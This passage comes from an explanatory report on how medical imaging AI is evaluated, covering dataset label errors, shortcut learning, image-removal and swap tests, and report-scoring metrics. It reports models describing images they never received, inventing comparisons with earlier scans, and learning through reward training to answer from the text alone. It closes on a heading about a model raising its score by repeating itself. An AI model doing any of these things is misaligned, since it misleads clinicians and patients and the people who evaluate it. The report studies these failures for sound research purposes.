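Later audits found more omissions. In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed 2,160 MIMIC-CXR studies and found 1,080 enlarged hearts, only 14 of which were identified in the collection's labels. Of the missed cases, 1,011 had reports that did not mention an enlarged heart, and 55 had reports that explicitly ruled it out.

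That 1% detection rate can't apply to the whole collection. Only 16 of the 2,160 sampled studies (0.7%) had a positive label for an enlarged heart, whereas *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* gives a rate of 15.7% for MIMIC-CXR. Almost all the sampled studies were labelled "no finding", and the sample was chosen so that half had enlarged hearts. The audit is good evidence that a heart may be enlarged even if the report doesn't mention it, but it isn't good evidence of how often labels are wrong.

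A language model can correct a label that came from misreading a radiology report, but it can't recover a finding that the radiologist never wrote down. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 reports from a public collection of chest CT scans. In a sample of 97 cases where the new labels differed from the existing ones, radiologists agreed with the new label in 72.

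Labels made by rereading the image are not always more accurate than labels taken from the report. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), radiologists labeled 650 X-rays without seeing the reports, and labeled the reports without seeing the X-rays. Of 794 findings marked positive on the images, 469 (59%) were negative in the reports. Of 618 marked positive in the reports, 245 (40%) were negative on the images. The radiologists often disagreed with each other about the images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.15 for atelectasis and 0.67 for fluid around the lung. They also lacked the patient's history, which whoever wrote the original report would have used to tell one cause of a white patch from another.

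The choice of labels changed which models ranked highest. For fluid around the lung, the models ranked almost identically on image labels and report labels (rank correlation 0.96). For atelectasis, the correlation among fine-tuned vision-language models was only about 0.21, so the best model on one set of labels could easily be mediocre on the other. Any claim that a model is the best for atelectasis therefore needs to specify which labels were used.

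### Repeat films and overlapping datasets

In ChestX-ray14, 43% of the patients have more than one film, and these patients account for 84% of the images. According to Oakden-Rayner, many are probably intensive care patients who had nearly identical X-rays every day. If a developer assigns images to training and test sets at random, most of the test patients will also be in the training set. With 80% of the images used for training, if a test film comes from a patient with only two films, there is an 80% chance that the other film is in the training set. The model can then score well by recognising the patient, which is a form of data leakage. Assigning all of a patient's images to the same set prevents this.

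Repeat films of the same patient also reduce a test set's effective size. Suppose 500 test images come from 100 patients with five films each, and a model's correctness on any two films of the same patient has a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the measured accuracy is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be with independent images, so the 500 images carry as much information as about 167 independent ones. For an accuracy of 86%, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points.

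Overlap is harder to spot when datasets incorporate one another, as happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020 and kept 415 after initial screening. In the final version, published in 2021, they examined 62 in detail and judged that none of the models had potential clinical use, according to the University of Cambridge (2021).

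The reviewers gave their reasons in the preprint, which covered 61 of the papers. They rated 54 as having a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the other seven as unclear in at least one. Only 13 papers reported an external test. In one of these, the researchers didn't know that their test collection contained both of the datasets they had used for training. The reviewers use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for collections assembled from other datasets and released under a new name.

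Sixteen papers took their comparison group from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, which they commonly did not mention. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well by telling adults from children. Reported accuracies for the most common network designs on X-rays ranged from 0.88 to 0.99.

A high risk of bias makes a model's score poor evidence that the model works, but it doesn't prove that the model fails. The experiments by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee provide evidence of failure for X-ray models built in the same way, because shortcuts accounted for most of the performance.

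Missing records made these problems hard to check. Many of the public COVID-19 images were compressed copies without the file header where a hospital stores details such as the scanner's maker, so nobody could test whether a model depended on those details. Headers that do survive are often incomplete. When Selby and colleagues checked 22,274 X-rays, the header field that describes the series named the view in only 56.5% of them. Anyone relying on that field would have mistaken 364 side views for frontal ones.

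### When the better model is the better user of shortcuts

A gain that passes all these checks may still come from a shortcut, and a more capable network may be better at finding one. In the invented hospital from the start of this report, a metal marker appeared in 90% of the sick patients' films and 10% of the healthy patients' films, and a faint shadow was visible in 60% and 20%, respectively. Suppose an old model shrinks its images so much that the marker disappears and only the shadow remains, while a new model works at full resolution and uses both in the best possible way for that hospital.

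| Model | AUC at the original hospital | AUC where markers are unrelated to disease |
|---|---|---|
| Old: shadow only | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| New: shadow and marker | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The second column assumes a hospital that marks the films of half its sick patients and half its healthy ones. The new model scores 0.24 higher than the old one on the benchmark but does worse at the second hospital, because it ranks a marked film without a shadow above an unmarked film with a shadow. A larger test set from the original hospital would only make people more confident in choosing the wrong model.

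A model's benchmark score can rise without its reliance on a shortcut rising too. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* increased the number of training films from 4,000 to 24,000. The AUC for pneumothorax on CheXpert rose from 0.80 to 0.85 for cases with a drain and from 0.70 to 0.77 for cases without, leaving a gap of 0.08. The score on the mixed test set, which rose from 0.74 to 0.81, does not show this gap. Changing the network's design may not help either. Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison across four public X-ray collections in which no design was consistently robust to a change of dataset.

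### What benchmarks do well, and how to build better ones

Benchmarks are good at exposing models that don't work. A model with an AUC near 0.5 on an internal test has learned neither the disease nor a usable shortcut, so testing it on patients would waste time. Rejecting a model because it had the second-highest score is riskier, as the shadow-only model shows.

Public data also let other researchers check a result, and much of what researchers know about shortcuts comes from the same datasets that made the shortcuts possible. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem in ChestX-ray14, and a Danish team confirmed it with a model trained on CheXpert. That team then released its own drain labels, which Kina and Petersen used in their 2026 experiment.

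Labelling confounds in an old benchmark makes it more useful. Neither ChestX-ray14 nor CheXpert originally had labels for chest drains. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) used NEATX, a dataset that adds drain labels to part of ChestX-ray14, to train a drain detector that was right on 97.1% of held-out films. Kina and Petersen had a weaker detector for CheXpert, with an AUC of 0.84 on 60 films, so they kept only the films on which it was most confident. Automatic labels make large tests practical, but a person should check a sample of them, since labelling errors can hide a real performance gap or make one appear where none exists.

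When a dataset records confounders, a benchmark's designers can match cases on them. For their test of enlarged hearts, Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues selected patients with and without the condition who were similar on ten features, including age, sex and implanted devices. Pacemakers and similar devices appeared in 10.1% of the films with an enlarged heart and 9.6% of the others, so a model that relied only on devices would have an AUC of about 0.50. A standard network trained on part of this set had an AUC of 0.85 on the rest. Matching rules out only those ten features as shortcuts, and the team has not yet tested the model at another hospital.

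Scoring each subgroup separately requires many patients. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 people with the disease in every subgroup. If only 20% of pneumothorax films lack a drain, a random sample would need about 1,250 pneumothoraces to include 250 without a drain, so deliberately collecting undrained cases takes less work.

Benchmark developers should also publish the scores of rules that use no signs of disease, such as Zech and colleagues' rule, which used only the hospital and reached an AUC of 0.861. Benchmarks with written questions need a similar check, because models can answer some of the questions without the image. Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend keeping some test sets hidden and accepting a new method only if its gain exceeds a threshold set for practical importance.

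The drawback of a matched test set is its artificial mix of patients. If half the patients in the set have the disease and a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, then 90% of its alarms are correct. In a clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, only 16% of the same model's alarms would be correct. Matched cases are the better test of what information a model uses, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the model also needs results from an ordinary mix of patients.

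## Removing or swapping the image in question-answering models

A vision-language model can answer a question about an X-ray correctly without using the X-ray. Many benchmarks pair images with written questions, and a question's wording alone may be enough to answer it. Researchers test for this by removing the image or swapping it for another patient's while keeping the question the same, much as others edited images to test classifiers.

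### How a question can give away its answer

Suppose a benchmark asks about fluid around the lung on 100 films, 90 of which show it, and about rib fractures on another 100, 10 of which show one. A program that answers yes to every fluid question and no to every fracture question gets 180 of the 200 right without seeing a film. This program is an image-blind baseline, a system or fixed text that is scored like the models but never sees the image. A model can learn the same regularities in training. Its language prior is what it would write from the text and its training statistics alone.

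Some questions contain clues to the answer beyond its base rate. "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies there is a fracture. In a multiple-choice question, the wrong options may be implausible, or the right one may tend to be the longest.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

The fracture question is one of 200 that *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) put to leading models without attaching any image. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they described visual details in more than 60% of their answers without mentioning the missing image or expressing any doubt. GPT-5, for example, wrote a structured report of a normal chest X-ray. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

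The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of image, without supplying the image. The model reported diseases far more often than normal results, and the most common included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, so the experiment imitates a case where software tells the model to expect an image but the upload fails. In their ordinary chat interfaces, the models flagged a missing image more often, until the researchers added a similar statement.

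*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that giving 10 base models further training in declining when the image is blank or wrong cut the rate at which they answered anyway from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models no longer answered about blank images, but they sometimes answered about a wrong image of the right kind or refused to answer about a valid one.

A model that describes an image it never received is dangerous in a hospital where uploads can fail, but it may still use the images it does receive.

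### What "70 to 80% of accuracy without images" means

Asadi and colleagues next ran four leading models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without images. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. Without images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average.

This ratio makes models look less dependent on images than they are, because it gives credit for guessing. If a model guesses on yes-or-no questions without images and gets 50% right, and gets 70% right with images, the ratio is 50/70, or 71%, although the text told the model nothing. One of the three medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions. A fairer version subtracts the guessing rate g from both accuracies:

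$$\frac{A_{\text{without}} - g}{A_{\text{with}} - g}$$

In the example, this gives 0. The table shows both versions for MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of 2,000 five-option medical questions, calculated from the scores that Asadi and colleagues published for three of the models.

| Model | Correct without images | Correct with images | Mirage score | After subtracting 20% for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
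| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

Without the images, all three models still did much better than guessing, so the text clearly helped. A doctor could often do the same, because many medical questions come with a case history. But the model that scored highest with images scored lowest without them. Asadi and colleagues state that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. In these figures, that is not true of Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 39.9 points from the images.

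The team proposes deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. This left only about a quarter of the questions on each of three benchmarks. Much of that loss could be due to chance. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, even if the wording revealed nothing. The remaining questions are also an unusual selection, since every model got them wrong without the image. On the microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing.

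### A text-only model that beat the radiologists

*Mirage* tested a language model that cannot accept images on ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. The model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers. On a private test set, it outscored every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays, although it had received no images. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers before this training.

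This is very strong evidence that many answers in ReXVQA can be worked out from the questions and options alone. Like the networks that detected disease on films with the lungs hidden, the text-only model reveals a weakness in the dataset but doesn't show that other models exploit it. The small model outscored the radiologists after training on 100,000 questions written in the same way, which they had not done. Its higher score is also not evidence of how well it could diagnose a patient, because a real diagnosis doesn't come with four options to choose from.

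### Why removal and swapping answer different questions

Researchers can remove the image to see what a model answers without visual evidence, or swap in a different image to test whether the answer matches what the new image shows.

Suppose a model reads every X-ray perfectly but answers "no" when asked about an abnormality if the image is missing. If 60 of 100 films are normal, it keeps 60% of its accuracy without images, which looks like heavy reliance on the text. But swapping each film for one with the opposite finding changes every answer, as it should. Conversely, a model could score badly without images because their absence disrupts its answers, yet make little use of them when they are present. As *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes, an answer alone doesn't show whether the model used an image that was present.

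Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested the same models with the image swapped and with it removed. When they replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three vision-language models that used X-rays answered no whenever they answered a question about a finding. One of them, Gemma-4-26B, usually objected that the photograph showed no chest. With no image, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer, while another of the three, Qwen3-VL-32B, kept 64% of its correct answers. The result of a removal test therefore depends on how the researchers remove the image and how each model responds when it is missing.

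### Exchanging one patient's X-ray for another's

The swap test is the main part of the June 2026 study. Lotfinia and colleagues put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight open-weight systems. In 1,852 of them, the question was whether a finding was present. The other 696 asked whether a sentence from a report, often containing a planted error, described the film. Five of the systems were vision-language models. Two were language models that received only the question. The last, a simple classifier on top of the image encoder RAD-DINO, received only the image.

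For each question about a finding, the researchers exchanged the X-ray for one from another patient with the same label, and then for one from a patient with the opposite label. They counted only questions that the system had answered correctly with the original film, and calculated two rates:

- the unrelated-image answer rate (UAR), the percentage of correct answers that stayed the same when the new film had the same label
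- the opposite-label flip rate (OFR), the percentage that changed when the new film had the opposite label

Some answers change simply because the film is different. The final measure, which the team calls the swap specificity premium (SSP), subtracts those changes:

$$\text{SSP} = \text{OFR} - (100 - \text{UAR})$$

Qwen3-VL-32B answered 1,150 of these questions correctly with the original film. Swapping in a film with the same label changed 25.7% of those answers, and swapping in one with the opposite label changed 48.4%. Its SSP is the difference, 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7. A system that ignored the film would never change its answer and would score 0, while one that read every film perfectly would score 100.

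| System | Changed, same label (%) | Changed, opposite label (%) | SSP | Accuracy, all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2 (findings only) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47.9 |
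| MedGemma-27B-text (text only) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40.7 |

(Gemma's SSP differs slightly from the difference between its two rates because it declined to answer some questions.)

The systems fall into three groups. The first four use the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B is unstable, because its answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it was reversed. The last three do not use the image. Two of them are text-only, but LLaVA-Med-7B is a medical model that receives the X-ray, and it answered yes every time. All eight systems fell into the same groups on another 1,380 questions about CheXpert X-rays.

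The team emphasises that the systems that use the image still kept about half of their correct answers when the new film had the opposite label. These unchanged answers may come from misinterpreting the new film rather than from relying on the text. The RAD-DINO classifier never receives the question, yet it kept 40% of its correct answers because it misclassified the new films. Qwen was right on 74.3% of the same-label films and 48.4% of the opposite-label ones, an average of 61%, so its modest SSP may also come mostly from misinterpreting films. The SSP shows whether answers follow the label at all, but a low positive value can't distinguish a model that interprets films poorly from one that partly relies on its language prior.

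A high SSP doesn't rule out shortcuts either. The team matched the new films only on the label of the finding being asked about, so a model that looked for chest drains would often change its answer correctly when a film of a collapsed lung replaced a film of a healthy one. But the groups stayed the same when the researchers kept only the questions where all the films had the same view, so differences in view are unlikely to explain the groups.

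### Balanced accuracy and the model that always says yes

Without seeing the images, MedGemma-27B-text correctly answered 55.3% of the questions it attempted, a higher score than two of the models that saw them. Its score drops to 49.8% if the questions it declined to answer count as wrong. Answering no to every question would score 52.0%.

The model scored highest, at 91.8%, on 452 questions about films on which radiologists had marked the finding. The correct answer to each of these questions was yes, and the model answered yes to 93% of all questions about findings. Gemma-4-26B, which was given the films, scored 4.5 points lower on the same questions.

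Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. It is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so films of sick and healthy patients count equally as groups, whatever their numbers. Of the 1,852 questions about findings, the correct answer was yes for 1,102 and no for 750. A model that always answers yes gets 1,102 right, for an accuracy of 59.5%. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

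On the 1,976 questions that required the image, the models that used images did better than the text-only model, but not by much. Balanced accuracy was 63.4% for Gemma, 61.0% for Qwen and 57.4% for MedGemma-1.5-4B, compared with 53.0% for the text-only MedGemma-27B-text. The image-only classifier reached 66.0% on the questions it could answer.

Balanced accuracy works here because Lotfinia and colleagues chose equal numbers of films with and without each finding for most of these questions. It would not show that the program that answered yes about fluid and no about fractures ignores the film. That program identifies 90 of the 100 abnormalities and correctly answers no for 90 of the 100 films without one, so its balanced accuracy is 90%. Its SSP would be 0 because it gives the same answer to each question whichever film it receives.

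### Hiding the finding, and the radiologists' scores

On the 452 films with marked findings, the researchers also blacked out the marked region. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's and 17.5% of Qwen's. Blacking out an equal area elsewhere on the film, usually in the mirror-image position, changed 15.3%, 9.6% and 13.5%. The marked region mattered more for all three models, but by only 4 percentage points for Qwen.

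Hiding the marked region often left radiologists' correct answers unchanged too, so the models' results don't show that they usually ignored the evidence. When two radiologists took the same test on 100 of the films, hiding the region changed 38% of one's correct answers and 13% of the other's. They had been told to judge from the rest of the film when a black rectangle covered the important part, and the rest often contained enough to answer. Radiologists who checked 120 of the marked regions thought that only about half covered the main location of the finding.

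The models' confidence did not indicate which answers depended on the marked region. Qwen's average confidence was 82% for correct answers that changed when the region was removed and 94% for those that did not change.

The same two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on 200 films, half with the finding and half without. The eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. The systems that used the images found about as many abnormalities as the radiologists but gave many more false positives, answering yes on 40% to 49% of the films without the finding. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists because they saw the films at 512 by 512 pixels, while the systems received them at 224 by 224.

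On a second set of 80 films, all showing the finding, three radiologists scored 81%, 74% and 59%. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by answering yes every time. Without results on films that lack the finding, such a set can't show that a model is better than radiologists.

### Rewording the question

A reliable model should also give the same answer when only the wording changes. For *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and used a language model to write 92,856 paraphrases that kept the meaning. In one pair, one question is whether there is a pneumothorax and the other is whether the X-ray shows a collapsed lung. Across nine models, the share of answers that flipped between yes and no ranged from 3% to 37%. Replacing a word with a synonym caused the fewest flips (6–8%), and changing how a question asked about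 presence or absence caused the most (25–35%).

A model that always answers "yes" never changes its answer, so consistency doesn't show that a model uses the image. The researchers therefore also replaced the X-ray with a blank image for three of the models.

| Model | Answers that flipped on rewording | Answers unchanged with a blank image | Answers changed with a random patient's film |
|---|---|---|---|
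| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

The most consistent model also changed its answers least when the image was removed. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest a trade-off between consistency and dependence on the image. Three models are too few to establish that, and CheXagent doesn't fit the pattern, because it flipped its answers most often but depended on the image less than MedGemma-4B.

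The last column is hard to interpret because the researchers chose the other patient at random. If 20% of patients have a finding, two random patients differ on it only 32% of the time, so a perfect reader would change only 32% of its answers. This is why Lotfinia and colleagues controlled the label when they swapped films.

Swapping in a visually similar image has a related problem. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, replaced each image with a look-alike that had a different recorded answer. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. But their method doesn't require both recorded answers to be to the same question, so the original answer could still be right for the new image. Models that start with low accuracy on a medical benchmark also have less accuracy to lose.

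Their comparison of training methods is more informative. One model received extra training on 23,000 medical image questions, with a reward for each correct answer. This raised its accuracy only slightly with images, from 56.5% to 58.8%, but from 34.5% to 54.8% without them. Rewarding correct answers seems to have taught it mainly to answer from the text, although some of the rise without images could come from attempting questions that the original model declined.

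Zafar and colleagues then trained a model with an added reward for changing its answer when a look-alike replaced the image. Accuracy with images rose to 63.3%. However, when the researchers scrambled the images, the new model kept the same answer for 70% of them, compared with 52% for the original model. It is therefore doubtful that the new model depends more on what the images show.

### Evidence that models do use images

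Many models lose a lot of accuracy without images, even after allowing for guessing. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), removing the images lowered the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-VL-4B from 53.9% to 36.5% on medical questions where guessing would score 25%. The mirage score would be 68%, in line with the leading models' average, but removing the images eliminated 60% of the model's lead over guessing.

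The largest comparison uses Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, tested 20 models on 2,579 questions with and without their images. Commercial models and general-purpose open models gained substantially from the images. The commercial models' average gain ranged from 5.7 points on the physicians' exam to 39.8 on the exam for public health nurses. The second figure is imprecise because the scores on that exam are all multiples of 1/36, which implies only 36 questions. Some of the gain may come from reading charts and tables, which these exams contain alongside medical scans.

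Models built specifically for medicine gained little from the images, and many of their correct answers stayed correct without them. Most of these models also did badly on the exams' text-only questions, where the best medical model scored 65% and the best commercial model scored 95.5%, so Xun and colleagues can't fully separate a failure to use images from a general weakness on these exams. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that a medical model makes better use of an X-ray than a general model does.

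### The strongest models against radiologists

Lotfinia and colleagues tested no commercial models, although their swap test needs only a model's answers and would work on any system that accepts images. The best recent comparison of commercial models with radiologists is Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a test of diagnosis. In September 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, found that radiologists correctly diagnosed 83% of 50 difficult cases, while the best model, GPT-5, correctly diagnosed 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, ahead of trainees at 45%.

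The second version, from July 2026, has 200 cases and was used to test 16 models. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists in the share of correct diagnoses. A diagnosis is much harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer, so such a score would be hard to reach without using the images, unless the text supplied with the cases contained strong clues.

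The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points on the main measure, which takes confidence into account, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A correct answer given with full confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that answered every case with full confidence and got 60% right would score 400. If it gave the same correct answers but said "I don't know" for the rest, it would score 1,200. The Decoder reports that several models would have ranked much higher if they had declined more often, especially the open and medical models, which attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

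## Judging written radiology reports

A report generator is a vision-language model that drafts radiology reports. Its output is harder to score than a yes-or-no answer or a diagnosis, because a report contains many statements, any of which can be wrong, and it can also leave findings out. Most researchers compare the draft with a reference report, the one a radiologist wrote for the same image. But radiology reports resemble each other, so a draft can be close to the reference even when the model hardly used the image.

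### Five words in a hundred

The usual training loss gives every token of the reference report the same weight. Suppose a report has 100 words of one token each. Five describe an abnormality, and the other 95 are stock phrases about normal anatomy. (All the numbers here are invented.)

| What the model learns to predict | Probability per word before | Probability per word after | Fall in total loss |
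|---|---|---|---|
| 95 stock words | 0.5 | 0.95 | 61.0 |
| 5 words about the abnormality | 0.1 | 0.5 | 8.0 |

Learning the stock phrases lowers the loss almost eight times as much as learning to describe the abnormality, and it doesn't require the image. If only one report in 20 contains the abnormality, learning to describe it lowers the loss by an average of just 0.4 per report.

The image still affects the loss. Once the model has learned the stock phrases, the five words account for about 70% of the remaining loss in the reports that contain them. But the model can reduce part of that loss using the text alone, because "effusion" is easy to predict after "small left pleural". Only a word or two really depends on the image. If the abnormality is rare and hard to see, the model may learn little beyond a language prior.

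### Clues in the text

Report generators can rely on chest drains or scanner differences, as classifiers do, but they can also learn shortcuts from the text of reports. Some of these shortcuts come from findings that usually occur together. An enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs (pulmonary edema) are both common in heart failure, so a model that has just written "enlarged heart" may add edema whether or not the X-ray shows it.

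Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *CWCD*, looked for signs of this in LLaVA-Rad, a chest X-ray report generator. On 100 X-rays, the model's attention weights on the image fell as the report grew longer, and those on the text rose. Part of this shift may occur simply because each new word adds to the text the model can draw on. Attention weights also don't show what caused a word, so the result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it.

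The stated reason for the scan is another clue, and some generators receive it along with the image. A request that mentions heart failure makes edema more likely before anyone looks at the image. Using that information is reasonable, but the doctor may then count it twice, once from the request and once through the generated report, as with falls in the hip fracture study.

A third clue is each hospital's reporting style. If radiologists at one hospital always comment on the ribs and those at another don't, a model that learns these habits will match the reference reports more closely without getting better at reading X-rays.

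### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

Radiologists often compare a new X-ray with an earlier one. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) searched the reports in MIMIC-CXR for 18 words that express such comparisons, such as "unchanged" and "prior". At least one appeared in 76.3% of the reports, although one of the words, "change", doesn't always express a comparison. Generators trained on these reports learned to write that a heart was "stable" or that it "remains" enlarged, without having an earlier scan to compare.

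The team trained a program to delete such words and used the cleaned reports to retrain a system that assembles reports from existing sentences. In the best version, the similarity of its reports to the references rose only slightly, from 0.229 to 0.235. Medical annotators had removed comparisons from those references too, so some of the gain could come from matching their style. Deletion also can't correct a sentence like "Heart size is stable", which contains no description of the heart and needs one added.

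In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of a model's reports referred to earlier scans it had not received. Removing sentences with such references from the training data cut the made-up references by 99.8%, while the score for correct findings fell by 4.0%.

Some newer report generators, such as MAIRA-2, can take an earlier image as input, which makes a real comparison possible. Others still make up comparisons. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes a report in which CheXagent-2 calls the outline of the heart "stable", although the model received only the current images and the reason for the scan.

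### One missing "no"

An invented reference report reads, "The heart is normal in size. There is no pneumothorax." Draft A leaves out "no" and so reports a collapsed lung. Draft B is correct but worded differently: "Normal heart size. No pneumothorax."

BLEU, a measure of word overlap borrowed from machine translation, checks what share of the draft's runs of one, two, three and four words also occur in the reference. It combines the four shares and applies a penalty if the draft is shorter. For draft A, which has nine words against the reference's ten, this gives

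$$\text{BLEU} = e^{\,1-10/9}\left(\tfrac{9}{9}\times\tfrac{7}{8}\times\tfrac{6}{7}\times\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{1/4} = 0.80$$

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both reports contain in the same order. All nine words of draft A are in that sequence, which gives it a score of 0.95. Draft B is the safer report, but it scores lower on both measures.

CheXbert is a program that assigns the 14 CheXpert labels to each report, and researchers then compare the labels. It should catch the missing "no". But the labels don't record side or size, so moving a fluid collection from the left lung to the right wouldn't change them. RadGraph extracts findings and body parts, marks each as present or absent, and records the relations between them. If it extracts "heart", "size", "normal" and "pneumothorax", draft A still matches on three of the four terms. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall,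 Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), written for the vendor Harrison.ai, extends this approach by matching synonyms and checking specifically for contradictions.

The newest metrics use a language model as the judge. GREEN's judge lists the findings that match and the errors that matter clinically, and the score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

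CRIMSON also weights errors by seriousness and takes the patient's circumstances into account. But it considers only abnormal findings, so it doesn't penalise a draft that omits "no pulmonary embolism" even when the doctor asked about that.

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) splits the judge's work into three steps. A language model first breaks each report into single findings, including normal ones. It then matches findings that concern the same thing, even if one report affirms what the other denies. Finally, fixed rules and the language model grade each difference. Every finding gets one of four levels of urgency, and the main score is the number of errors above the lowest level.

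| Metric | Draft A (false pneumothorax) | Draft B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.80 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| CheXbert | pneumothorax label wrong | labels correct |
| RadGraph terms matched | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| GREEN | 0.5 | 1 |
| RadMatch significant errors | 1 | 0 |

These results follow from the metrics' definitions, assuming that the programs and judges read both drafts correctly.

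### Agreement with radiologists

Researchers usually test a metric by checking whether it ranks reports as radiologists do. For ReXVal, six radiologists counted the errors in 200 candidate reports for 50 X-rays. RadEvalExpert contains 624 drafts by three report generators. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, a τ of 0.6 means the rankings put 80% of report pairs in the same order.

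The first two columns of results come from Corbière and colleagues. The third comes from *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026), which compared reports only when they described the same X-ray.

| Ranking by | ReXVal, all reports together (τ) | RadEvalExpert, significant errors (τ) | ReXVal, pairs on the same X-ray in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 45% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 50% |
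| CheXbert | – | – | 59% |
| RadGraph | 0.57 | 0.01 | 65% |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 74% |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 77% |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | – |
| Number of words in the draft | 0.59 | 0.24 | – |
| Another radiologist | 0.81 | – | – |

Word count predicts errors on ReXVal better than BLEU, ROUGE-L or RadGraph. Long reports have more room for mistakes, and complicated cases tend to have long reports, so a metric can do well in the first two columns partly by tracking how difficult the cases are. Comparing reports on the same X-ray removes that advantage, and word overlap then does no better than chance. Comparing only drafts for the same study also shrinks RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON on RadEvalExpert from 0.27 to 0.10.

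When Corbière and colleagues simply asked RadMatch's language model how many significant errors a draft contained, its answers agreed with the radiologists (0.81 on ReXVal) about as well as RadMatch's full procedure did. The full procedure's advantage is that it leaves a record a person can check. Three radiologists reviewed its decisions on 60 studies and confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. They agreed less often about seriousness, downgrading 25 of 100 errors that RadMatch had classified as significant.

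Radiologists also disagree about which errors are serious. Two radiologists who reviewed a new set of CT reports had an agreement of 0.69 on the total number of errors but only 0.40 on the number of significant errors, so no metric could closely match both of them on significant errors.

### How a model raised its GREEN score by repeating itself

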